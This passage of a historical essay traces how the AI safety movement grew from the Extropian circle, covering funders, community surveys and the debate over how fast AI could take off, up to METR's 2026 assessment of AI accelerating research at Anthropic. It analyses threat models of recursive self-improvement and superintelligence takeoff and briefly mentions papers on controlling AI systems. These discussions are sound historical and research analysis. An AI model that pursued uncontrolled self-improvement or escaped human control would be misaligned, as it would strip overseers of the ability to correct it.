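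The evidence for the larger claim is weak in OpenAI's case. Altman was in a position to know, but Musk's quarrel with Page and his loss of DeepMind are more immediate explanations. Musk had also taken some of his fears from Bostrom, as Fortune (2020) notes. Bostrom was another member of the Extropians list, so this influence is still connected to it.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped develop Skype. He told Edge that he and the founders sold their shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005, and that he then left gradually. He had played no part in the Extropians' discussions and came to AI risk later, by reading Yudkowsky's essays. In the winter of 2010–11, he and Edwin Evans, another technology entrepreneur, matched gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000.

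A few months later Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called Tallinn to ask what the institute had achieved. The two edited the record of the call together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Tallinn answered that the institute's most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem, and that it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He said he knew little of its research and thought it had enough money for its current work. But he put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits", and compared himself to a man with a terminal disease, who doesn't ask whether this is the ideal moment to look for a cure.

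Karnofsky was not persuaded. He saw few of the technical credentials he would expect from people trying to advance AI, and he doubted that anyone could design safety tools for machines that nobody yet understood. A third man on the call, Dario Amodei, said that the idea of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was so vague that it probably "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Tallinn replied that he had programmed for most of his life and could vouch for the institute's staff as very intelligent and immersed in the problem.

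Among the donors, Tallinn is the clearest example of someone whose ideas the institute influenced. It had few results to show him, and he gave because he had accepted its argument. He later helped to found the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and he donated to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

Tallinn also invested in companies that were building the machines he feared. He has said that his fund joined only DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, though some accounts wrongly list him among its original backers. At the price Google paid for DeepMind, that stake was worth about $6.5 million, four times the donations MIRI records under his name. Fortune also counts him among OpenAI's early backers. In 2021 he led the first large funding round, of $124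 million, for Anthropic, which Amodei and others had founded after leaving OpenAI. Ten years earlier, in a phone call with Amodei and Karnofsky, he had said that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not".

It is hard to tell whether such investments make AI safer. DeepMind's founders argued that people who understood the risks should be the ones to build AGI, and Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in doing so. But the same reasoning led Musk and then Amodei to start more laboratories, and each one added to the race.

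### The Future of Humanity Institute

Tallinn's and Musk's donations to Oxford supported people from the old list much more directly. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute throughout its existence, with Sandberg as his longest-serving colleague. Drexler later joined the staff, and Hanson was a research associate. Salaries and the name of an old university were a great advantage for a circle that had argued mostly by e-mail. In March 2012 the only other major research institute working largely on existential risk was the Singularity Institute.

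Oxford also gave AI developers a respectable place to hear the argument. Tallinn told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had urged colleagues at the Winter Intelligence Conference there to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right!"

The institute hired newcomers such as the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, lead author on a 2012 paper about how to control a superintelligence that only answers questions, and over time they outnumbered the Extropians. By the institute's own account, the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020. Oxford closed it in April 2024. Some of its staff had already left for AI companies, including Allan Dafoe, who had led its work on AI governance and whom LittleSis lists as a strategy and governance head at DeepMind.

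### Where the money comes from now

Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of "close connections with transhumanism", with Thiel and Tallinn as key funders. Accounts for the whole field would best show how much of that connection remains, but nobody publishes them, and the AI companies don't itemise their safety spending. MIRI's donor list is a useful substitute because if Extropian money still dominated anywhere, it would be at MIRI, the organisation that grew most directly from the Extropians' circle.

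| Donor | Total given to MIRI | Share of listed gifts | Connection with the 1990s circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million | 40% | None as a donor |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | $5.4 million | 14% | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million | 8% | Indirect: Tallinn is its main funder |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million | 4% | Indirect: a reader of Yudkowsky |
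| Thiel Foundation | $1.6 million | 4% | Thiel posted in the early discussions |
| All others listed | $11.9 million | 30% | Mixed, mostly small donors |

These percentages are shares of the roughly $40 million that MIRI credits to people and organisations who gave at least $5,000 and agreed to be named. The Atkinses are not on the list. Two anonymous cryptocurrency investors whom MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* includes among the largest supporters are also missing, so the true percentages for everyone else are a little lower. Even if Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund count as heirs of the Extropians along with Thiel, the three together have given only about a sixth of the listed money. These totals don't account for timing, though, and $100,000 in 2006 probably did more for the institute than $1 million would today.

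By a rough estimate, more than nine-tenths of current AI safety money comes from outside the 1990s circle. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) distributes a fortune made at Facebook, governments fund their own institutes, and AI companies pay their own safety staff. The least certain part of the estimate is how to count donations from Tallinn, who gives to many organisations besides MIRI. If his money counts as Extropian because Yudkowsky persuaded him, the figure is lower, perhaps eight-tenths.

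Several important safety organisations began without an Extropian founder or donor. The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with money from Open Philanthropy.

The ideas spread further than the money did. The third edition of Russell's standard textbook, written with Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in 2009, seven years before the Berkeley centre opened. GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew, heard of the problem from the same people. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) attributes everything its author knew about the issue to LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with Michael Vassar, then the Singularity Institute's president. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend giving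 to the institute, but Open Philanthropy later became the institute's largest donor.

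## Who takes part, from the 2002 Extropian poll to recent surveys

Hughes reports the earliest figures on the Extropians as a group, from a poll of their mailing list in February and March 2002. More than 80 per cent of respondents were male, and more than half were under 30. Fifty-six per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15 per cent wanted some other political arrangement, usually a minimal state. Respondents were also asked when "the next major breakthrough or shakeup" would reshape humanity's future. The average answer was 2017, and only 21 per cent expected no such event.

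Nobody has asked the AI safety field the same questions, so any comparison has to rely on surveys of neighbouring groups. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members several times. Hughes (2007) counts more than 1,100 responses to the 2004 and 2005 rounds, from a membership that was 45 per cent American. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, describes the third survey, published that January. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports the results of a questionnaire funded by the Terasem Movement, another transhumanist organisation. A year later the IEET, an institute founded by Hughes and Bostrom, polled its own readers. About half of them called themselves "technoprogressive", a label that began as a left-wing answer to libertarian transhumanism. The figures below are for that half.

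*Survey Results* reports LessWrong's first reader survey, from 2009, and *2011 Survey Results* reports a much larger one. The most useful figures on alignment researchers are in AE Studio's 2024 *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran one survey for technical alignment researchers and another for effective altruists who don't do technical alignment work.

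| Year and group | Respondents | How organisers found them | Men | Age | Politics | Ties to transhumanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, Extropians | List participants | Poll of the list | Over 80% | Over half under 30 | 56% libertarian or anarchist | Members of a transhumanist list |
| 2008, World Transhumanist Association | Members | Membership survey | 90% | – | – | Members of a transhumanist body |
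| 2009, LessWrong | 166 | Post on the site | 96% | Mean 27 | 45% libertarian, 38% liberal | 3 people signed up for cryonics |
| 2011, LessWrong | 1,090 | Post on the site | 89% | Mean 27 | 34% liberal, 32% libertarian, 27% socialist | 47 people signed up for cryonics |
| 2012, Terasem | 818 | Social media and futurist websites | 90% | 55% under 30 | 33% liberal, 27% libertarian, 17% socialist | Sought out as transhumanists |
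| 2013, technoprogressives | About 200 | IEET's readers | 91% | – | 69% liberal or social democratic, 14% libertarian right (several answers allowed) | 65% strongly support it |
| 2024, effective altruists | About 250 | Posts on two forums | About 67% | Most over 30 | 80% progressive | – |
| 2024, alignment researchers | About 125 | Posts on two forums | Almost 90% | Most under 30 | 55% progressive | – |

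### What the samples can show

Everyone in the table chose to answer, and the number who did depended largely on publicity. LessWrong's survey drew 3,083 people in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. In *2023 Survey Results*, Screwtape (2024) describes advertising the survey in one place after another and seeing responses rise over the next day or two. *2012 Survey Results* mentions people who had built their lives around the community but never took the survey, because they used its chat channel or just went to meetups. Over half of the 2012 respondents said they had not taken the survey the year before.

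The Terasem sample depended on a few enthusiasts with large followings. One of them, David Orban, told nearly 3,000 Facebook friends and more than 9,000 followers elsewhere about the survey. Amara Angelica, who edited a futurist website, declined to link to it because of concerns about privacy and methodology.

AE Studio found almost all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so it will have missed most alignment researchers who read neither. About 18 per cent of its alignment sample said they led or helped lead an organisation, probably partly because the sample over-represented leaders and partly because the field had many very small organisations.

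These percentages are therefore not reliable to within a few points. Large differences are more reliable, especially where one organiser used the same method on two groups, as AE Studio did. LessWrong's readers are also a poor stand-in for AI safety researchers. In 2011 only 43 of the 1,090 respondents worked in AI, and slightly more respondents named an engineered pandemic as the most worrying existential risk than named unfriendly AI.

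### Why so many men

One explanation of the sex ratio is that the AI safety field inherited it from the Extropians list. Hughes wrote in 2002 that few women took part, and that some had left, citing an "adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argumentation". If the field's founders then recruited through their friends and forums, they could have passed the imbalance on. A rival explanation is that alignment research recruits from computer science and mathematics, which were mostly male long before the list existed.

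Work in computing is a poor explanation for why the transhumanists themselves were mostly men. Of Pellissier's respondents, 90 per cent were men, but only 28 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, and 13 per cent worked in arts, design, entertainment or sport. Libertarian politics doesn't explain it either. The World Transhumanist Association had a wider range of political views than the Extropians but was at least as male. The technoprogressives were too, although 27 per cent of them called themselves feminists.

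These results also make it less likely that the list's manners were the main cause, since groups with different forums and politics had much the same ratio of men to women. But all of these groups drew on overlapping networks, so recruitment through friends could still explain the ratio. The subject may also appeal more to men. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, men gave an average chance of 24.7 per cent that someone alive at the time would reach the age of 1,000, while women gave 9.2 per cent.

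The shortage of women in computing explains much more of the gender imbalance among alignment researchers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), studies suggest that women make up 18 per cent of AI researchers worldwide. At that rate, a random sample of 125 AI researchers would include 22 or 23 women, while AE Studio's sample had about a dozen. The pool the field hires from therefore explains most of the gap from an even split. The remaining shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce in a random sample, but AE Studio's sample was not random. It had looked for respondents on LessWrong, whose readers are overwhelmingly men, so the shortfall may reflect the forum's readership more than the field.

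The effective altruists point the same way. They share forums and some donors with alignment researchers, and AE Studio recruited both groups by the same route, but men outnumbered women only two to one among them. If the old networks were doing most of the work, the gap between the two groups should be much smaller. (AE Studio did exclude technical alignment researchers from the effective altruist sample, which widened the gap somewhat.)

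LessWrong's history gives the network explanation a little more support. When the first survey ran, a few months after the site opened, its users were largely readers of Overcoming Bias, and 5 of the 166 respondents were women. By 2011 the survey had more than six times as many respondents, and the share of women had nearly tripled, to 8.4 per cent. Many newcomers had arrived by routes unconnected to the old lists, including 18 per cent who came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

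It is harder to say whether women then left because of the style of argument. One reader reanalysed 822 of the 2011 responses and found no difference in sex ratio between people with strong and weak ties to the community. If the tone had steadily driven women out, the group with strong ties should have had a higher share of men. The test is weak, because the whole survey had only 92 women and missed anyone who read a single hostile thread and never came back.

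The male majority is therefore weak evidence of inheritance from the Extropians, because the male majority in computer science explains it about as well. Hughes's account of women leaving is still good evidence about the Extropian list itself.

### Politics changed most

Most Extropians who answered in 2002 were under 30, as were most alignment researchers in 2024. Politics changed far more than age. Most of the 2002 respondents were libertarians or anarchists, while 55 per cent of the alignment researchers were progressive. AE Studio's samples included only four conservatives among the alignment researchers and two among the effective altruists. Differences in wording can hardly explain so large a change, although the surveys used different labels and an American libertarian might tick "progressive" on a question about social attitudes.

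The share of libertarians on LessWrong fell from 45 per cent in 2009 to 32 per cent in 2011, but their number rose from 62 to 352. Few seem to have changed their minds; other people joined faster. A reanalysis of the 2011 survey found that the longest-standing members were the most likely to be libertarian, and attributed this to the site's beginnings on Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog. If so, LessWrong inherited these politics from Hanson's part of the old circle, and growth later diluted them.

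The libertarian share of LessWrong readers continued to fall, but slowly. In 2024 libertarians were still 27.5 per cent of the readers who gave their politics, behind liberals at 36.4 per cent. The AI safety field had meanwhile begun recruiting from universities and effective altruism, where libertarians are scarcer, which probably moved its politics further from libertarianism. Transhumanism had already broadened politically, independently of AI safety, since liberals outnumbered libertarians in Pellissier's 2012 survey.

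Some trace of the older outlook may survive. In AE Studio's questionnaire on moral values, alignment researchers leaned towards valuing liberty, while effective altruists leaned away from it. The difference could equally come from engineering, where valuing liberty is common.

Belief in a singularity did not depend on libertarian politics. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* reports that 58 per cent of the radical leftists in its 2013 survey supported singularitarianism, against 45 per cent of everyone else. The expected date of the singularity did change. LessWrong's median guess was 2067 in 2009 and 2080 in 2011, at least half a century later than the Extropians' average.

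### Whose harm counts

The groups in the table were also mostly white. White people made up 94 per cent of those who gave their race in LessWrong's first survey, 85 per cent in Pellissier's and 91 per cent among the technoprogressives. Critics argue that such similar people will tend to notice the dangers that threaten people like themselves.

Critics can point to some incidents involving race among the earlier transhumanists. Bostrom sent a racist e-mail to the Extropians list in 1996. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a neo-Nazi website had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. Most people in the argument that followed abhorred Nazism, but they disagreed about whether to expel the site, and the ring's owner dissolved the ring instead. In early 2002 the World Transhumanist Association voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism.

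In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) quantifies the criticism, arguing that the scope of AI safety determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Silva used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook papers on AI ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

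Part of this result follows from the definitions. Silva took the meaning of "safety" from the companies' own risk frameworks, which centre on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and told the models to classify most work on social bias as ethics. A paper mainly about racial bias could therefore rarely count as a safety paper. Silva acknowledges this problem and adds a check on vocabulary that does not depend on the classification. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The others included studies which found that toxicity filters and alignment training, both safety measures, work badly for speakers of African American English. The lack of safety language in these studies is harder to explain away, because the harm they found came from safety work itself.

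The link to membership is less secure, because Silva did not measure who wrote the papers. Very little of the work in the same count was about catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most were about interpreting, attacking or training models, and 37 per cent described no harm of any kind. Technical researchers who write about models rather than people would produce much of this pattern whatever their sex or race.

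The replies Silva quotes come from interviews in 2023. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Anyone who thinks extinction is reasonably likely will find that ranking hard to dispute, and extinction would kill people of every race. But the ranking doesn't justify leaving out discrimination altogether. Nvidia's risk framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes, so companies can write rules for discrimination as well as extinction.

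AE Studio provides better evidence that who takes part affects the research. It found that male and female alignment researchers disagreed about some of the field's basic questions, including whether alignment work needs an engineering background. The sample had only a dozen or so women, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies much on it.

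## The argument that AI would take off suddenly

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than any human. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he put on his website in 1996, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, estimated how long it would take. Engineers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years. He asked what would happen once computers did the engineering and thought faster after every doubling.

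Human-level AIs need two years for their first doubling. They then run at twice the speed, so another two years' worth of thinking takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next one three months, and the series has a finite sum:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. This added a timetable to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. People in the field call the loop recursive self-improvement. An AI improves itself or designs a successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. Yudkowsky thought his timetable was pessimistic, because the AIs in it became faster but no smarter. The 1998 version of the essay has computers reaching human level around 2035 at the old rate of progress, while the version quoted in Papworth's blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005) gives 2021.

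### How much work a doubling takes

The calculation depends on the unstated premise that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one instead takes twice as much work as the last, the AIs need two years of thinking for the first doubling, four for the second and eight for the third. But they also think twice as fast during the second as during the first, and four times as fast during the third. Every doubling therefore still takes two calendar years, as it did when humans did the work, and there is no sudden takeoff.

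More generally, if each doubling takes *k* times the work of the one before, it takes *k*/2 times as long. For any *k* below 2, all the doublings together still take a finite time, 4/(2 − *k*) years, which is four years if *k* is 1, as Yudkowsky assumed, and eight years if *k* is 1.5. If *k* is 2, every doubling takes the same time, and if *k* is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though the AIs keep getting faster.

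Hanson came close to making this objection in 1998. He had recently published his own account of sudden growth, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), in which an economy can grow in a slow mode or a fast one. In the slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits investment, while in the fast mode only the world's wealth limits it. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about 150 years. A new technology might bring the switch sooner, but only if it greatly raised the return on investment.

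On 17 September 1998 Hanson told the Extropians list that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth", meaning sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. He asked which earlier kinds of growth Yudkowsky would accept as comparisons, such as the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities or the domestication of animals. Yudkowsky answered that many others shared his view, including Moravec and Drexler, and that he didn't "know or care about" economic growth. He was predicting a definite event, the creation of a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power.

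Hanson (1998) objected the next day, in a message titled *Singularity*, that this was too vague. He pointed out that computers already beat people at arithmetic by such factors, so a better measure of intelligence would be the income a thinker could earn by solving real problems. He also asked for a date, since most people would accept that a superintelligence might arrive within a billion years and Yudkowsky was evidently claiming more than that. Finally, he asked why nobody had published a coherent analysis if so many experts agreed with Yudkowsky.

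Half an hour later, Hanson called the passage on doublings the closest thing to a coherent argument he had seen. He read it in two ways and found fault with both. If hardware progress depends on all the thinking in the world, including that done by human brains, it should have started much earlier, because the population had grown for centuries without computers improving at all. If it depends only on the thinking that goes into hardware research, the doubling time should have shrunk as the number of researchers rose. Hanson believed it had not shrunk in proportion and asked whether anyone had figures.

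In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Hanson was right that doublings get harder, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to. The increase was spread over some twenty doublings, so each took only about 15 per cent more work than the one before. With *k* at 1.15, the explosion takes 4.7 years instead of four.

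The more serious problem is that chipmakers have to build factories and wait for test results, which takes time however fast their engineers think.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the calculation as an illustration, "not a technical argument", and that it was implausible as an actual scenario. He wrote that nothing justified an endless series of doublings, and that the scenario left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He called it a "least-case argument", meant only to show that once technology can improve intelligence, people can no longer judge the speed of progress by human history.

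His own forecast was more extreme than the essay's. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could have an AI of more than human ability running within five years, and that the singularity would follow "between one hour and one year later". He said he believed in it because he thought he could build it, which Hanson had no way to check.

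### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Ten years later the two argued again, for several weeks, on Overcoming Bias. MIRI afterwards published the posts as a book. By this time Hanson was himself predicting growth that most economists would consider wild. In June 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he described history as a series of abrupt transitions between economic eras, each much faster than the one before. Econlib (2008) quoted his forecast that the next transition, if it was like the last two, would speed up growth by between 60 and 250 times. A world economy that doubled every fifteen years or so would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". (Dividing fifteen years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, so the "week" looks too short.)

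Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that machines could make growth extremely fast. They disagreed mainly about whether one small project could get there alone while the rest of the world stayed much as it was. Hanson thought it could not. He wrote in the IEEE article that a tractor has thousands of parts, and that even a spectacular improvement to one usually improves the whole only a little. On this view, an AI that got much better at one kind of research would soon be held back by slower progress in the others.

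In the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company called UberTool, which claims that its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon be able to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of this. He was thinking of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who had hoped in the 1960s that his team's computer tools would help it build better tools, and so on. The team invented the computer mouse, but it never got far ahead of everyone else.

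Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to be doing something of "the same order of Cool" as the invention of animal brains. He accepted that ordinary tools produce weak feedback. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined engineers at the chipmaker Intel with much newer or much older computers on their desks. He guessed that chips would then double in seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen, because the speed of those computers was not what limited the work. He thought the feedback would become powerful only when the improvements went into the researchers' own minds.

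They also disagreed about where a mind's ability comes from. Hanson thought most of it comes from a huge stock of knowledge and specialised skills, which the whole world accumulates and no single team could produce. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the design of minds might be enough. He pointed out that the human brain is a scaled-up, modestly revised ape brain, yet only humans have walked on the Moon.

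Neither man has been proved entirely right. Companies use one fairly simple design for nearly everything their language models do, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the models had to learn from a large share of everything people have written, using billions of dollars' worth of chips, and several companies reached similar results within months of each other. An investor who judged AI start-ups by Hanson's view would have correctly expected rivals to catch up but badly misjudged how much the leaders would be worth.

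### Fast and sudden are different things

Bostrom turned the disagreement into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but at a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than they do. From then on, optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence, and takeoff is explosive unless recalcitrance rises fast enough to offset the increase. He thought takeoff was more likely to take between minutes and a few years than to take decades.

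The formula is useful for sorting arguments, but it can't be used to predict anything without a figure for recalcitrance, which is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal. Recalcitrance also depends on the unit used to measure intelligence. If a fixed team doubles a computer's speed every two years, recalcitrance is falling when speed is measured in operations per second, because each doubling adds twice as much as the last, but it is constant when progress is measured in doublings. There is no agreed unit for intelligence, so people can look at the same history and disagree about whether improvement is getting harder.

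In 2018, Christiano proposed a test that avoids the problem by measuring world output. He predicted that output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now, and doubling in one year means 100 per cent. He called this sequence a slow takeoff, although it would involve by far the fastest growth in history.

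Christiano's main argument against a sudden takeoff was competition. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is still extremely valuable. Companies will therefore spend heavily on each step, leaving few large improvements for a newcomer to make all at once. Yudkowsky's best reply was again the example of apes, whose brains improved slightly for millions of years with little effect until one species took over the planet. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected for the ability to produce technology, whereas AI companies are trying to build useful machines and would notice a profitable improvement early.

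However, world output may be a poor measure of AI progress. A company could use its best AI only for research, as several partly do already, and go from human-level to far superhuman systems while shops, farms and building sites carried on as before. World output might then not complete either doubling until takeoff was over.

The word "slow" has also caused confusion, because speed and continuity are separate questions. Yudkowsky's 1996 series has no jump, since the AIs pass through every intermediate speed on the way to infinity, but they still get there in four years. A jump without a fast takeoff is also possible. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, released thousands of times more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive, but a full hydrogen bomb wasn't tested until seven years later.

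Safety depends on both whether AI progress comes in jumps and how fast it is. Without jumps, researchers can study each system before a somewhat more dangerous one arrives, and can learn from mistakes that do limited harm. But if new systems arrive a week apart, researchers may have no time to learn anything. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still argued in their 2025 book that humanity would get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. A sudden jump would make that claim more plausible, but very fast continuous progress could leave people in nearly the same position.

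### The modern model

Forecasters now mostly write the argument as an equation, with the constants left out:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) R^l

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it can do on a given set of chips. R is the research effort that goes into improving it. The exponent l is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

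Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^l / A^b. With a constant number of human researchers, R stays fixed, so growth slows as A rises. But if AIs do the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more research, and R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(l−b), so it rises as the software improves if l/b is above 1. If l/b is below 1, progress slows because the AIs run out of easy ideas faster than they gain ability.

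The 1996 essay is a special case of this model, in which l is 1 and b is 0. The following table varies b, keeping l at 1 and the first doubling at two years.

| b | l/b | Work for each doubling | Years for the first four doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the 1996 essay) | Infinite | Same as the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Explodes after 4 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times the last | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | Explodes after 6.8 years |
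| 1 | 1 | Twice the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady growth |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.8 times the last | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | Slows down |

"Explodes" only means that growth speeds up until it reaches some limit the model leaves out, because no real quantity becomes infinite. The curve is continuous in all four rows.

The equation came from economics, not from the Extropians. Jones, one of the economists who counted the chip researchers, published a version of it in 1995 to explain why economic growth had not accelerated even though there were many more scientists. The AI safety field took the question from the Extropians' mailing list, along with Hanson's habit of treating it as an economic one.

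Estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the ratio is above 1, and therefore that the loop accelerates, is only about 58 per cent. The ratio could also start above 1 and fall below it as the best ideas run out, so progress would surge and then slow.

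### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until 2026 nearly all of this was theory, because AI did too little AI research for anyone to measure the loop. That year Anthropic gave access to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

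METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated that progress on tasks with well-specified goals was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

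When METR included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

A faster pace does not by itself show that AI is improving AI, because one good new method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found an earlier change in April 2024, when the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast. Around that time, companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

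METR's judgement about the cause is therefore more important than the 1.9 figure. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

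Outsiders cannot check that judgement. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR more than they should have to, though METR had little to gain from exaggerating. It took no payment, and several people close to it had expected a smaller effect. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

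Mowshowitz also notes that METR found no visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. If METR is right, this is evidence for a ratio above 1, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

The internal data favour Christiano on continuity. Some of the apparent suddenness came from Anthropic's decisions about what to release. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that there was one step up with Mythos, which the company restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and no other change of pace. That argument doesn't hold when the scores of unreleased models are included.

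### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled.

Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. AI is speeding up only the algorithms, so they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to increase by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final estimate of the increase in labour was roughly ten times, with a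 lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

These figures imply a much weaker feedback loop than the 1996 essay did. Yudkowsky assumed that researchers who think ten times as fast finish each doubling in a tenth of the time, but Cotra estimates that they take about half the time. Hanson had identified much of the reason in his argument with Clemmensen, when he said that the expensive part of research was the grunge work of trying ideas out.

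The same point applies to l/b. If experiments count for half of research and the computing power for them does not grow, the exponent on labour halves. A ratio of 1.2 measured while both inputs were growing would then fall to 0.6, well below the threshold. But more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which raises the ratio again. Given these opposing effects, Davidson and Houlden's wide range seems about right.

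A weak feedback loop can still be dangerous, because the speed-up could compound. Cotra concluded that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Three months later, the group published a much larger revision, mainly because of METR's assessment.

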